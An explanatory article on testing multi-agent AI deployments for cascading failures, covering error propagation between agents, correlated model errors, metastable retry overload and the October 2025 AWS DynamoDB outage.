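# Testing multi-component AI deployments for cascading failures

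## Why testing each component misses cascading failures

A multi-component AI deployment is a service made up of language models, the tools they call, databases, message queues, and often people who review the results. A component is any one of these parts that can fail or pass on a fault. An agent is a language model that chooses and takes actions, usually by calling tools or messaging other agents. Developers mostly test components one at a time, which takes few resources and is easy to repeat. In a cascading failure, a fault in one component causes faults in others, so that the total harm exceeds that of the first fault. Tests of single components can all miss such a failure because each test uses a prepared input, and the problem is often in what the components send each other.

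### Faults, failures and cascades

A fault is a local defect or disturbance, such as a worn seal on a freezer door. A failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it should, as when the food spoils. A fault can exist for months without causing a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) explains that when component A delivers something wrong to component B, A's failure becomes a fault for B, which can then fail and pass the problem to C. Whether the chain reaches the user depends on how much redundancy the system has and whether anything uses the part that went wrong.

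A silent failure raises no error or alarm when it happens. A freezer that thaws during a power cut and refreezes before breakfast has failed silently. (The term for this in Avižienis and colleagues is "unsignaled failure". They keep "silent failure" for a component that produces no output at all, which is nearly the opposite case.)

A cascade starts with a trigger, such as a car breaking down at a junction. Drivers divert through side streets, and buses that never use the junction run late. An emergent failure comes from how components interact, so testing each one alone would not reveal it. For example, two people trying to let each other pass in a corridor can keep stepping the same way, even though each is behaving sensibly.

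A feedback loop is a path by which a component's output affects its own later input. For example, a rumour of a petrol shortage sends drivers to fill their tanks, which empties the pumps and confirms the rumour. The queues may persist even after everyone has heard that the rumour was false. A failure that a feedback loop sustains after its trigger has gone is called a metastable failure.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large services, defines a cascading failure more narrowly, as one that "grows over time as a result of positive feedback". That definition suits overloaded servers, the chapter's main subject. AI deployments need the broader definition because the narrower one would exclude a wrong fact that passes once down a line of agents and causes damage at the end. The chapter lists ordinary triggers: a few crashed processes, a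 new software version, planned maintenance, and gradual growth in users.

### Containment

Containment is any mechanism that stops a fault from spreading. Engineers who run online services rely on a fairly standard set:

- A timeout, or deadline, limits how long one component waits for another.
- A retry sends a failed request again.
- A retry limit caps the repeats, either for one request or for a whole server.
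- A circuit breaker cuts off calls to a component that keeps failing, then lets a few through to see whether it has recovered.
- Load shedding turns some requests away as a component nears overload, so that it can finish the rest.
- Failover moves work from a failed component to a working one.

All of these respond to components that are slow, overloaded or down, but they don't check whether an answer is true. That requires an independent check, such as a second person reading a contract.

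Retries and timeouts spread failures when they are badly configured. In an example from Google, an overloaded database sits beneath three layers of software, each of which makes up to four attempts at a failed request. One click can then produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. A timeout that is too long can also spread failures. For example, a group of servers with 1,000 worker threads might receive 1,000 requests a second and finish each in a tenth of a second, which keeps about 100 threads busy. If 5% of requests hang and the timeout is 100 seconds, the hung requests alone need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads, five times as many as exist. About 80% of all requests then fail instead of 5%, even though every server is working as configured.

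The chapter also warns that code which never runs in normal operation often fails in an emergency. Chaos engineering means experimenting on a system, often by breaking parts of it on purpose, to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in real use. Resilience engineering is the study of how systems, including the people who operate them, cope with events nobody anticipated.

### A refund service with seven components

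An online shop might automate its refunds with a system of seven components. An intake agent reads the customer's message and opens a case. A records-search agent finds the order and summarises it. A decision agent applies the refund policy, a checking agent reviews the decision, and a payment tool sends the money. A human review queue takes any refund above $200 and any case where the decision and checking agents disagree. The seventh component is a model service, which runs all four agents on the same language model through one shared interface.

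On 20 April, a customer requests a $120 refund for a coat. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of the order. The customer ordered the coat 47 days ago, on 4 March, but the order went through a European warehouse that writes the day first, so the record shows 04/03/2026. The records-search agent reads this as 3 April and writes a clear summary saying that the customer ordered the coat 17 days ago. The decision agent compares 17 with 30 and approves the refund. The checking agent receives the summary and the decision but not the record, repeats the comparison and agrees. No person sees the case because the amount is under $200 and the agents agree. The payment tool receives a valid amount and a valid account and pays the refund. The shop has lost $120, and its dashboard shows a refund completed without errors.

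The decision agent would have passed a component test, because approval is the right answer for a case with an order date of 3 April. The checking agent and the payment tool would have passed in the same way. A test of the records-search agent might have exposed the misreading, if someone had thought to include the warehouse's date format. But no test of that agent alone could show the emergent part of the failure, which is that everything after it would let the misreading through, because that depends on what information the checking agent receives.

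A cascading failure can also reinforce itself. Suppose the payment tool adds the note "refunded, ordered 3 April" to the order record. When the customer writes again about a scarf from the same order, the records-search agent finds the ambiguous date alongside a clear note that resolves it incorrectly.

The misreading is an ordinary mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in recorded runs of agent teams and lists 1,430 runs in which agents failed to retrieve, interpret, share, verify or use evidence correctly. In 715 runs, the agents missed the evidence they needed or attached it to the wrong thing. These counts come from research traces and don't provide a failure rate for a working refund desk.

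### What the 99% calculation leaves out

Suppose each of the seven components works 99% of the time, and a refund needs all seven. If their failures are independent, meaning that one component's failure has no bearing on whether another fails, the chance that everything works is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93.

About seven refunds in a hundred go wrong even though every component scores at least 99%, which is already reason to test the whole service. But the assumption that components fail independently does not hold for a service like this one. A component's 99% score measures its performance on test inputs, which are usually correct. If the decision agent receives a wrong date, its chance of deciding correctly drops to almost zero.

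Shared components can make failures coincide, as when an outage of the model service stops all four agents. This can raise the success rate above 93%. If all seven components failed on exactly the same requests, 99% of refunds would go through. Coinciding failures do harm when one component is meant to catch another's mistakes. An obvious repair to the refund service is to show the checking agent the original order record. Suppose the records-search agent misreads one date in 100, and the checking agent independently misses one misreading in 100. Then one date in 10,000 is misread without being caught. If both agents fail on the same dates, the rate is one in 100. Testing each agent separately would not show which rate applies.

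Research on groups of language models suggests that real checkers sit uncomfortably close to the bad case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. To express how much independent information the panel held, Kohli used a standard formula for the effective number of votes,

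n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n comes to 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous it was right only 90.9% of the time.

People disagree about many of those sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, though Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Competition mathematics problems provide a cleaner test because they have definite answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 such problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Neither voting among those models nor selecting one of their answers could have got those 17 right. A statistical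 model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3% of problems, so a team that checks its models two at a time will underestimate how often they all fail together. The true rate is uncertain because all the models failed on just 17 problems; Chen's interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

When models get the same question wrong, they also tend to give the same wrong answer, which makes the error harder to catch for a checking agent that looks for disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models failing a benchmark question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model. Using better models may not solve this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the more accurate models agreed more often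 when both were wrong.

These are question-answering tests, not trials of agents at work, so the size of the effect in a refund service is unknown until someone measures it there. Still, they cast doubt on the popular remedy of buying the checking agent from a different vendor. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families, which is only a small gain in independence. A few lines of ordinary code that look up the warehouse and parse the date by its format would probably add more independence, because they would fail on different records from the ones that confuse a language model.

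A component test normally starts each case afresh, so it misses feedback from earlier cases. In the running service, the note left after one wrong refund makes another more likely.

### Earlier warnings from machine learning

Engineers met these problems before anyone deployed teams of agents. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) described them in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* under the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a conventional program, interfaces let a programmer change one module without changing the rest, but a learned model has no such boundary because it adapts to the quirks of its inputs. If an input signal has always been slightly off, the model has probably adapted to the error, and a colleague who corrects the signal without announcing it will then make the model's outputs worse.

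Sculley and colleagues also described hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. If the first is improved, people click differently on the second, which then changes its behaviour too. The systems can belong to different companies. A bug in one firm's stock-prediction model can alter its trading, which changes the prices that a rival's model learns from. Nobody would find such a loop by reading either system's code. A related hazard is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing.

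The 2015 paper drew on its authors' experience and reported no experiments. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) measured an example of a self-defeating improvement, which it defined as an update that improves one model by its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model to suit the update. In the example, a driving system uses one model to estimate depth from a pair of cameras and other models to detect cars and pedestrians from those estimates. A new version of the depth model cut its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the retrained car detector's precision score fell from 39.91 to 38.75.

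The likely cause was a mismatch of goals, since the new depth model did better on nearby objects but worse on distant ones, and most cars are far away. The drop is modest, but the score of one of the two pedestrian detectors fell much further, from 34.42 to 27.64, on a test that counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were better. Wu and colleagues traced this to the detector's training data, which also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained the detector on nearby pedestrians alone, the upgrade raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. The same improved component could therefore harm or help the detector, depending on how the detector was trained.

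The same could happen to the refund service. If its developers had tuned the decision agent's instructions to an older model's behavior, switching the shared service to a better model could make refunds worse. The switch would also change all four agents on the same day.

### What free text adds

The components in those older systems passed numbers and fixed fields to each other, while agents mostly pass prose. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional network protocols have explicit ways to detect many communication errors. Checksums reveal corrupted data, and timers and retransmission deal with lost messages. But a message in natural language can lose a condition, arrive out of date or refer to the wrong case and still be readable. In one of the paper's examples, a message loses the part that contained evidence, and the verifying agent accepts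 the rest.

Readable errors also persist. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes how an agent's unfaithful statement can enter the conversation that all the agents share, where other agents later treat it as a valid premise. In the refund case, the summary reported a doubtful reading of an ambiguous string as "ordered 17 days ago." Nothing in that phrase showed the ambiguity, so the downstream agents had no reason to question it.

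Multi-component AI deployments still have conventional software bugs, and a model that receives faulty input because of one may carry on anyway. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a bug report from PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agent teams. One agent handed a task to another, but the software added the user's message to the chat history only after the model had processed the handoff, so the receiving agent got no task. Either agent would have passed a test that gave it a complete message, because the defect was in the order of two steps between them.

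## Models of how errors spread and how overload persists

A mathematical model can cover thousands of configurations that nobody has time to test, but it leaves out most of the system. There are two main types of cascading failure model. One type tracks a wrong claim, such as the refund service's misread order date, as agents pass it on. The other tracks requests, queues and retries, regardless of whether the answers are correct.

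### A wrong claim in a network of agents

Epidemiologists model an infection by asking how easily it passes between people and how fast they recover. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, apply the same approach to a false claim. In their model an agent adopts the claim when its output states the claim or depends on it. Quoting the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. The model uses three quantities:

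- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t.
- β, the transmission probability, is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- δ, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, for example because it checks a source.

It also needs the topology, which is the pattern of who sends information to whom. Each agent's probability then changes according to

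sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t),

where fᵢ(t) is 1 minus the product of (1 − β sⱼ(t)) over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that didn't hold it and now picks it up. Each message might fail to persuade the reader, and fᵢ(t) is the chance that they don't all fail.

While the claim is still rare the equations simplify, and the claim's reach grows each round by a factor of about

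(1 − δ) + βρ,

where ρ is the spectral radius of the communication graph. The claim spreads at first if this factor exceeds 1, which is the same as saying that βρ exceeds δ.

The spectral radius measures how strongly a network multiplies whatever passes through it. The calculation starts with a 1 beside every agent. At each step, every agent's number becomes the sum of the numbers beside the agents it reads from. The radius is the factor by which the total grows per step in the long run. If four agents all read each other, every 1 becomes 3, then 9, then 27, so the radius is 3. With one coordinator and four workers that talk only to the coordinator, the total runs 5, 8, 20, 32, 80. It quadruples every two steps, so the radius is 2. In a one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0. The second agent's number drops to 0 a step later, and eventually every number is 0,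 so the radius is 0.

For fully connected agents, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. In a team of four, this gives a growth factor of 0.975 + 0.37 × 3 = 2.085. If one agent starts with the claim, the expected number of agents holding it in the model is about 2.09 after one round, 3.03 after two and 3.58 after three. The number doubles only in the first round because few agents are left to convert after that.

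### Testing the spread threshold

The fitted values come from teams of five agents in four arrangements. The table also lists the spectral radius of each arrangement and the early growth that follows from it.

| Arrangement of five agents | Radius ρ | β | δ | Early growth per round | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | × 2.46 | 98% |
| Star (one coordinator) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | × 2.34 | 100% |
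| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | × 0.995 | 92% |
| Chain with some backward links | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.02 | varies | 82% |

According to the threshold, the claim should have faded in the one-way chain, but it reached 92% of the agents. The mathematics is correct but covers only whether a claim can build on itself, which it can't do in a chain because it never returns to an agent that has already passed it on. It can still travel from one end to the other, which takes four handovers in a chain of five. The fourth arrangement adds a backward link between each pair of neighbours with probability 0.3, which gives a 76% chance of at least one loop, yet the claim reached fewer agents there than in the plain chain.

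The coat refund was also a chain, because the misread date reached the payment without coming back. The note the payment tool left on the order closed a loop, and any loop raises the radius to at least 1. The threshold can therefore indicate that an error may reinforce itself, but it doesn't predict whether an error will reach a given component.

Even for that purpose, it is crude when agents rarely correct themselves. With δ = 0.025 and a radius of 3, any β above 0.8% crosses the threshold, and with δ = 0, any loop crosses it.

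The fits deserve some caution. The "claim" was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if it repeated the codeword exactly, so β measured copying more than belief. Each fit adjusted two numbers to match only four points. β also ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across the different wirings, but it should not depend much on the wiring if it describes how easily an agent accepts a claim. Perhaps an agent that reads four messages gives less attention to each.

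The model also treats the messages an agent reads as independent attempts to persuade it. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads messages from three others holding the claim has a 1 − 0.63³ = 75% chance of adopting it. If all three took the claim from the same summary, and would persuade the reader in exactly the same cases, the chance would stay at 37%. The formula could also underestimate the chance, since an agent may find matching reports more convincing together. Independence is a poor assumption for the refund service, where every agent runs on the same language model.

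### Following a false notice through six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested a meaningful claim, an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source. They wrote it into one agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. This is an example of fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault to see how a system responds. They repeated the test in six software frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents per team. In five of the frameworks, every agent relied on the notice in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. The teams included reviewers, but they did not stop the spread.

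In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, the spread depended heavily on where the fault entered. A notice given to the coordinator reached every agent. When a worker received it instead, the rate fell to 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

These rates are probably higher than ordinary mistakes would produce, because standing instructions come from the operator and agents have little reason to doubt them. A bare false claim placed in an ordinary message rarely reached the final output, although it did in 46.7% of runs on one set of mathematics problems in MetaGPT. Injecting a fault through an agent's instructions is therefore a better test of how far an accepted error spreads than of how often agents accept one.

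Xie and colleagues built a filter between the agents that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on the claims they support, returns contradictions to the sender for rewriting, and labels or looks up the rest. The researchers planted one false claim in each run. It stayed out of the final output in 89% of runs on the filter's lightest setting and 94% on the strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The lightest setting's worst result was 58.3%, in one condition on LangGraph. The strictest setting used 57,610 tokens (word fragments) for each usable clean result, compared with 12,749 for self-review.

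When the filter could detect errors but not block them, 3.1% of outputs stayed clean, hardly better than the 2.2% with no filter. A system that detects errors therefore also needs a way to act on them. The filter also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built for these tasks. In the refund service, it would need the original order record and the warehouse's date format. A developer who knew to supply those would probably have fixed the records-search agent first.

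Here the spread threshold overpredicts adoption, the opposite of its error for the chain. In four diagnostic cases with the filter on, the fitted values were still above the threshold, but only 4% to 18% of agents had adopted the claim by the end. Growth was so slow that the runs finished before the claim could spread widely.

### Measuring each agent's response

A single β for the whole team doesn't identify which agent to repair. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure each agent separately and then calculate what the whole workflow will do. Their method, REPA, runs the same task twice under the same settings, once with an injected fault and once without. A separate language model compares the runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from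 the source and irrelevance.

REPA then fits two relationships for each agent:

change in input = A × (changes arriving from the fault and from other agents)

change in output = M × (change in input)

A and M are matrices, or tables of numbers, because a change of one kind can produce a change of another. For three agents in a row, the prediction is

final change = M₃A₃ × M₂A₂ × M₁A₁ × injected change.

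If the workflow branches, the contributions of the separate paths add up. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, REPA treats each round as a new step.

This example uses invented numbers and only one kind of error. The records-search agent passes on 90% of any change in the order date, and the decision agent passes on 80% of any change in the summary. The checking agent gives the summary and the decision equal weight and passes on 90% of the mixture. A change of 1 in the record becomes 0.9 in the summary, 0.72 in the decision, and 0.9 × (0.45 + 0.36) = 0.73 after the check, so the checking agent lets through most of the error it is meant to contain.

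Yu and colleagues tested whether REPA could rank experimental conditions by how strongly a fault changed the final answer. Across three Qwen language models, its average rank correlation was 0.84 on questions it had not been fitted to, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. A regression that predicted the final change directly from the injected change, ignoring the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA was hardly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. A team could use REPA to choose which faults to test first, but not to estimate how much each fault would change the final answer.

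Results on the accompanying benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, show the same split. The benchmark has 1,500 questions in ten sets, covering subjects such as DNA and blockchain as well as puzzles that need several documents. Rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The DNA and photosynthesis sets had correlations of 0.93 and 0.82, but their average errors in size were 0.02 and 0.39, respectively.

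The method can also help trace a failure back to its source. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, a related calculation identified that agent 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most succeeded 43% of the time, partly because a fault can also greatly change the behaviour of working agents downstream.

REPA's linear equations are a poor fit for decisions with a cut-off, because they imply that halving the input change halves the effect. The refund decision stays the same if the records-search agent reads 47 days as 45, but the shop pays if the agent reads 47 as 29. The measurements behind the 0.84 also have a weakness, because the scoring model received a description of the injected fault, along with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. The researchers' later check of scoring reliability did not cover those scores. The experiments used only Qwen models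 answering questions in fixed workflows. In one repair experiment, healthy teams got only 32% of questions right, so stronger agents may respond to faults quite differently.

A factual error in the agents' shared input cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over six workflows. The same kind of error given to a single agent cut it by about 2 to 4 points. Testers who inject faults into only one agent at a time could therefore miss most of the damage that an error in shared input would do.

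### Loop gain

Loop gain is the factor by which one trip around a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. The disturbance dies away if the gain is below 1, but if the gain is above 1, it grows until something outside the loop stops it. The spread threshold applies the same idea to a whole network.

Two booksellers provided an unusually clear example in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how a researcher in his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, while the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91.

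Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules, which Adweek quotes. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

A price that rises 26.8% a day doubles in about three days and grows more than tenfold in ten. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Then someone at profnath apparently noticed. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* recounts that profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook's program followed to $134.97. If both programs had kept running under the same rules, prices would have started climbing again.

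Each program did what its owner presumably intended. Undercutting a rival by 0.17% is ordinary competition, and a seller with better ratings might well charge 27% more. Prices ran away because the product of the two ratios was greater than 1. Even a markup just above about 0.17% would have had the same effect, only more slowly.

The refund service's note has a loop gain too. Suppose one customer in five writes again about the same order, and the wrong note then causes another wrong refund 90% of the time. The gain is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so each misreading leads to 1 / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 1.2 wrong refunds in total, which is only a nuisance. But if a developer showed the agents recent decisions from the same warehouse as examples, one wrong decision could influence dozens of later cases. The gain would exceed 1 if each wrong decision caused more than one further error on average.

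### How overload outlives its trigger

Retries form another loop, which can keep a service down long after the original problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) provides a framework for these metastable failures. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues later searched public incident reports for more of them in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. The framework distinguishes three states. A stable system recovers by itself from any disruption. A vulnerable system works normally, but a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable state.

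Suppose the refund service's order database can handle 100 lookups a second. If a lookup gets no answer before its deadline, the records-search agent resends it once, and the database processes both copies.

At 40 new lookups a second, the service is stable. Even if a network fault makes every lookup time out, the retries raise the load to only 80 a second, and the database catches up.

At 80 lookups a second, the service is vulnerable, although on an ordinary day it looks as healthy as it does at lower loads. If a ten-second network fault makes every lookup time out, the agent's retries double the load to 160, which is more than the database can handle. The queue grows until every answer arrives too late, so the agent keeps retrying every lookup and the load stays at 160 even after the network recovers. To end the overload, the operator has to switch off the retries or hold new lookups below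 50 a second until the queue clears.

More retries widen the vulnerable range. In Google's example, where one click leads to 64 attempts on the database, the database would be sure to recover only if normal demand stayed below 1/64 of its capacity.

Separate tests of the database and the retry code would both pass. To find the fault, a tester has to overload the two together, remove the overload, and see whether the service recovers.

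Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. The objection is fair, and testers can borrow from those fields. Bronson and colleagues left open the practical question of how to build systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has seen yet.

### Predicting the tipping point

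Later models try to identify the danger before an outage occurs. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) describe a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the researchers raised demand to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. With a queue limit of 150 requests, the server was still failing when the simulation ended half an hour later, but with a limit of 35 it recovered.

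The likely reason is how long requests wait in the queue. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so the client has stopped waiting by the time the server reaches its request. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, which is within the deadline. The longer queue kept the failure going here, although it might seem to offer more protection against a surge.

The predictions came from a continuous-time Markov chain, a model that moves at random between states at rates that depend only on the current state. Each state is defined by how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting to be retried. For each combination, the model shows which way the system tends to drift. In this example, the drift turned towards collapse at around 40 queued requests with 30 or more waiting to retry. A developer can calculate these tendencies in milliseconds, try thousands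 of settings, and reserve the slower simulations and real load tests for the suspicious ones.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to recovery times. Its main example is a server that receives 9.5 requests a second and can handle 10. Ten minutes after a 200-second surge, the queue was still full. Cutting arrivals to 8 a second let it drain quickly, as the model had predicted. Alvaro and colleagues also point out that the standard textbook queue, which has no retries, can be stable or unstable but never metastable. This may be why queueing theorists had given the problem little attention.

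The models need correcting against more detailed ones. Alvaro and colleagues had to adjust the deadline in their model from 9 seconds to 10.54 seconds before its behaviour matched the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues found 20% more retries after the surge when they ran a stand-in service on real infrastructure than when they simulated it. They add that a prediction has little practical value to the people running a service until a test on the real system confirms it.

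### Disagreements about metastable failure

Researchers differ on whether a metastable failure ever ends by itself. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) describes the loss of throughput as permanent and offers a model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. Alvaro and colleagues prove that in their model a full queue will almost surely drain eventually. Their result depends on the assumptions that clients give up after a set number of retries and that chance lulls in demand let the server catch up. The difference may be small in practice, since their model gave a time scale of 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, for one example with two servers.

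Researchers also disagree about what causes metastable failures. Isaacs and colleagues define a metastable failure as a congestion collapse that sustains itself. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is only a common symptom. They attribute the failures to a loop between components that each recover well on their own but disturb one another while recovering, combined with bad scheduling (the order and timing of their actions).

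In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' version of the retry example, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients retry every four steps until they get an answer. After a large surge, the server spends much of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered, while new requests wait behind them. The usual remedy is to turn requests away, but the researchers prefer to put retries in a separate queue and serve new requests first. More clients then get an answer in time and stop retrying, so the backlog clears.

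Their best evidence is an incident at a large gaming platform in which servers oscillated between active and asleep. A cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active and monitored their heartbeats, the regular messages that show a server is running. After some servers crashed, the others became so busy that they missed heartbeats. The manager treated them as failed, put them to sleep and woke replacements. Servers went to sleep almost at once but took longer to wake, and by the time the replacements were ready, they were overloaded too. They missed their own heartbeats and were put to sleep in turn. The cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

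This case shows that a tester who watches only for long queues and low throughput might miss a metastable failure. Overload was certainly involved, though, so the case isn't evidence that metastable failures can happen without it. The proposed fix was to delay each sleep command for longer than the waking time and the heartbeat deadline combined, so that replacements always started before any component went to sleep.

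Farahbakhsh and colleagues also criticise Markov chain models for having no memory. Such a model can't distinguish a queue of 100 new requests from a queue of 100 repeats. Their own tool runs a simplified simulation of the system many times and records where it drifts. For a cluster of 40 servers, 1,000 runs took about three minutes. The simulation can leave out important details too, but it can represent the order of requests in a queue.

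They prove that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure requires a cycle of components in which each can disturb the next. A developer can therefore rule out this kind of failure by showing that the system has no such cycle. If there is a cycle, whether it causes a failure depends on timing. The refund service has at least one possible cycle besides its retries. Customers who wait too long for human review may write again, and each new message can open another case for the same reviewers.

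It is hard to know whether the map of cycles is complete, because a cycle can involve something few developers would think to include, such as temperature. In one cited incident, an air-conditioning failure overheated a server. Temperature-management software put the server to sleep, and a load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

Both families of model also miss cases where overload produces wrong claims. Suppose the refund service treats a missed deadline at the checking agent as agreement, so that customers don't have to wait. During a surge, the checking agent falls behind and wrong refunds go through unchecked. The queueing models would count those cases as finished work, and the models of spreading claims have no queue, so they can't represent the backlog.

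## Documented outages in computing and markets

A model contains only the components its author thought to include, but a real outage can involve anything that was running at the time. After a serious outage, the company responsible often publishes a post-mortem, an account of what failed, how engineers repaired it and what they plan to change. Good post-mortems are detailed enough to show where a test could have caught the problem.

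### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region started an outage that lasted into the following afternoon and disrupted the messenger Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). The sequence below, in Pacific time, comes mainly from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

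The outage began with the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up DynamoDB's name in the domain name system (DNS) to get the numerical address of a load balancer, which shares requests among servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, so software keeps the addresses current. One component, the planner, regularly writes a new plan for which load balancers should receive traffic. Three identical updaters, in separate groups of data centres, apply the plans, and any one of them can do the whole job if the others fail.

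That night, two of the updaters got in each other's way:

1. One updater checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then fell far behind while waiting for its turn to make changes.
2. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer plans. A faster updater applied the newest and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed updater, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the newest plan for DynamoDB's main address with its own old plan.
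4. The faster updater's clean-up deleted that old plan, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

From 11:48 pm, programs that looked up DynamoDB got no addresses and no error, because the lookup itself succeeded. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained this in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The updaters couldn't repair the record because each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, and that plan no longer existed. All three updaters ran the same code, so all three got stuck. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 am.

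A test that switched off one or even two updaters would have passed. To expose the race, a tester would have had to slow one updater while the others kept working, until its plan was old enough to delete.

The failure spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's lease manager holds a temporary claim, or lease, on each physical machine and renews it by checking the machine every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

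DynamoDB's return removed the trigger, but the lease manager did not recover. It had to renew leases across the whole region at once, and there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. The company had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and began restarting selected lease managers at 4:14 am, which emptied the queues. The last leases returned by 5:28 am, three hours after DynamoDB recovered. That was longer than DynamoDB itself had been unreachable.

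The recovery then caused another failure. New virtual servers started up faster than a separate system could send them their network settings, because that system had a backlog too. Health checks, which decide whether a server can receive traffic, ran on servers whose settings hadn't arrived. Servers failed a check and left service, then passed the next check and returned. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and its delays set off automatic failovers that took healthy capacity out of use. AWS engineers ended the cycle at 9:36 am by turning off automatic failover. The gaming platform that Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied had gone through a similar cycle.

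In one of the night's smaller failures, the website where customers open support cases moved to another region, as designed, but then locked out legitimate customers. The site was designed to bypass an account-information component whenever that component failed to respond. The component did respond, but with invalid data, so the bypass never activated. A test that only switched the component off would not have found this problem, so a tester also has to make the component return invalid data.

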